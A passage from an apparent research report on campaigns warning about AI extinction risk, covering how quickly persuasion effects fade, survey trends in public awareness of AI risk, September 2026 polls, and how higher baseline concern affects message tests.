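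The effects of conversations also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with British adults about political issues, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Its participants were contacted again five to ten months after a conversation with either a chatbot or a human persuader.

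| Kind of message | Delay | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Various, 18 experiments | About 10 days | 44% |
| Opinion articles | 10 days | 52% |
| Opinion articles | 30 days | 50% |
| Chatbot conversation (2025 study) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbot conversation (2026 study) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human conversation (2026 study) | 5–10 months | 5% |

In the later study, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These rows come from different countries, subjects and methods, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that a persuasive message loses about half its effect within weeks and most of the rest within a year.

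If the effects of AI warnings fade at the same rate, the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first study would shrink to about 3.4 points after a month and perhaps 1 point after ten months. These estimates are extrapolated from other topics, and even the 6.8 points may be too high because the study had no control group. The effects of AI warnings could also last longer than those of most messages. Few people in 2022 had heard a serious argument that AI might cause extinction, so the idea was new to most, and later news could remind them of it. A campaign can also repeat its message, which these experiments didn't do.

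The choice between warning about everyone's death and warning about humanity's lost future is more like framing, at least when both messages describe the same event. If the immediate difference between them were d = 0.1 and only 18% of it survived, a second wave would have to detect a difference of 0.018. That would take

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.018² ≈ 48,400

people in each group, far too many for any ordinary study. If the difference does fade that fast, it would matter mainly for things people do straight away. A signature on a petition still counts after the signer has lost interest. In the 2026 study, by contrast, chatbots raised people's donations to charity on the day, but about four and a half months later they had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

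### A more worried public

Campaigners also now address a public that is more aware of AI risk than it was during the early tests. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years," and it counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, after the summer of 2026.

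The last rise, of 10 points, has a margin of error of about 7 points if each survey had about 300 people, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The 34% figure itself is less reliable. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, whose users are more liberal and educated than Americans in general, and it says the figure means little on its own because some people don't answer seriously. The question also misses people who find the danger plausible but don't think of it unprompted. In Britain, Rethink Priorities estimated in 2024 that 9% of adults would name AI without prompting, whereas about 17% had picked it from a list in a 2023 YouGov poll.

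The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement in May 2023, between the Observatory's second and third surveys. Despite the publicity, the share of respondents who named AI was only 3 percentage points higher the following April, a difference that could be due to chance. Awareness may have risen that summer and then faded, as it does in the persuasion experiments, or the statement may never have reached many people.

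### The polls of September 2026

By September 2026, prominent figures in the AI industry were warning the public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report on a poll for Politico. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Three polls that September asked about the danger in different ways.

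| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News, published September 18 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

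Quinnipiac's total of 73% is higher than Politico's 63%, but the polls asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that concern rose in the second half of the month. A person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. The CBS question is even broader, since an AI model that harmed a few people would count. Politico and Jain also asked different questions, so comparing Politico's 37% who saw a significant or near-certain risk with Jain's 27% from early summer doesn't measure a rise.

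More respondents to the Quinnipiac poll were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). A majority (53%) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure that had changed little since March. The events of the summer may have made people more afraid for humanity's survival, but they don't seem to have made opinion of everyday AI much more negative.

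None of these polls can show whether people were responding to a warning, or to which one. The executives' appeals, the Hugging Face incident, the news coverage and the progress of AI itself all reached the public within a few months, and no comparable group of Americans heard about only one of them. Asking people which warnings they remember wouldn't solve the problem, because those who already worry about AI pay more attention to such news. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% saw marketing, but these judgments of the speakers don't establish that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

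Pollsters could get closer to an answer if a new warning made headlines during a survey. People interviewed the day before the news should be similar to those interviewed the day after, so a sudden jump would be fairly good evidence that the warning caused it. The jump might still fade within weeks.

### How a higher baseline changes a test

High concern at the start leaves a message less room to work, just as high support for an off switch does. Suppose a message wins over 20% of the people who aren't yet concerned. With 40% concerned at the start, it adds

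60 × 0.20 = 12 points,

but starting from Quinnipiac's 73%, it adds only

27 × 0.20 = 5.4 points.

To add another 12 points, a message would have to persuade 44% of the remaining skeptics, who are probably harder to persuade than those it has already convinced. Consistent with this, the average conversation in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinion by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

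A control group in late 2026 has also heard many warnings about AI before the experiment begins. If people who receive an extinction message respond no differently from the control group, this may be because both groups had already heard the same argument on the news, so it would be a mistake to conclude that such warnings don't work.

Higher concern could also make a message more effective. A person who dismissed AI catastrophe as science fiction in 2023 may be willing to listen after reading about a real incident, and less embarrassed to agree when most other people are worried too. Messages about what to do could gain the most, because a proposal for safety tests makes little sense to someone who sees no danger. Support for particular rules and willingness to vote on the issue could therefore still grow even if concern doesn't.

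These forces could change the ranking of messages as well as the size of their effects. Extinction came last in the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues in October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages and a similar sample would be a cheap way to check whether extinction still ranks last.
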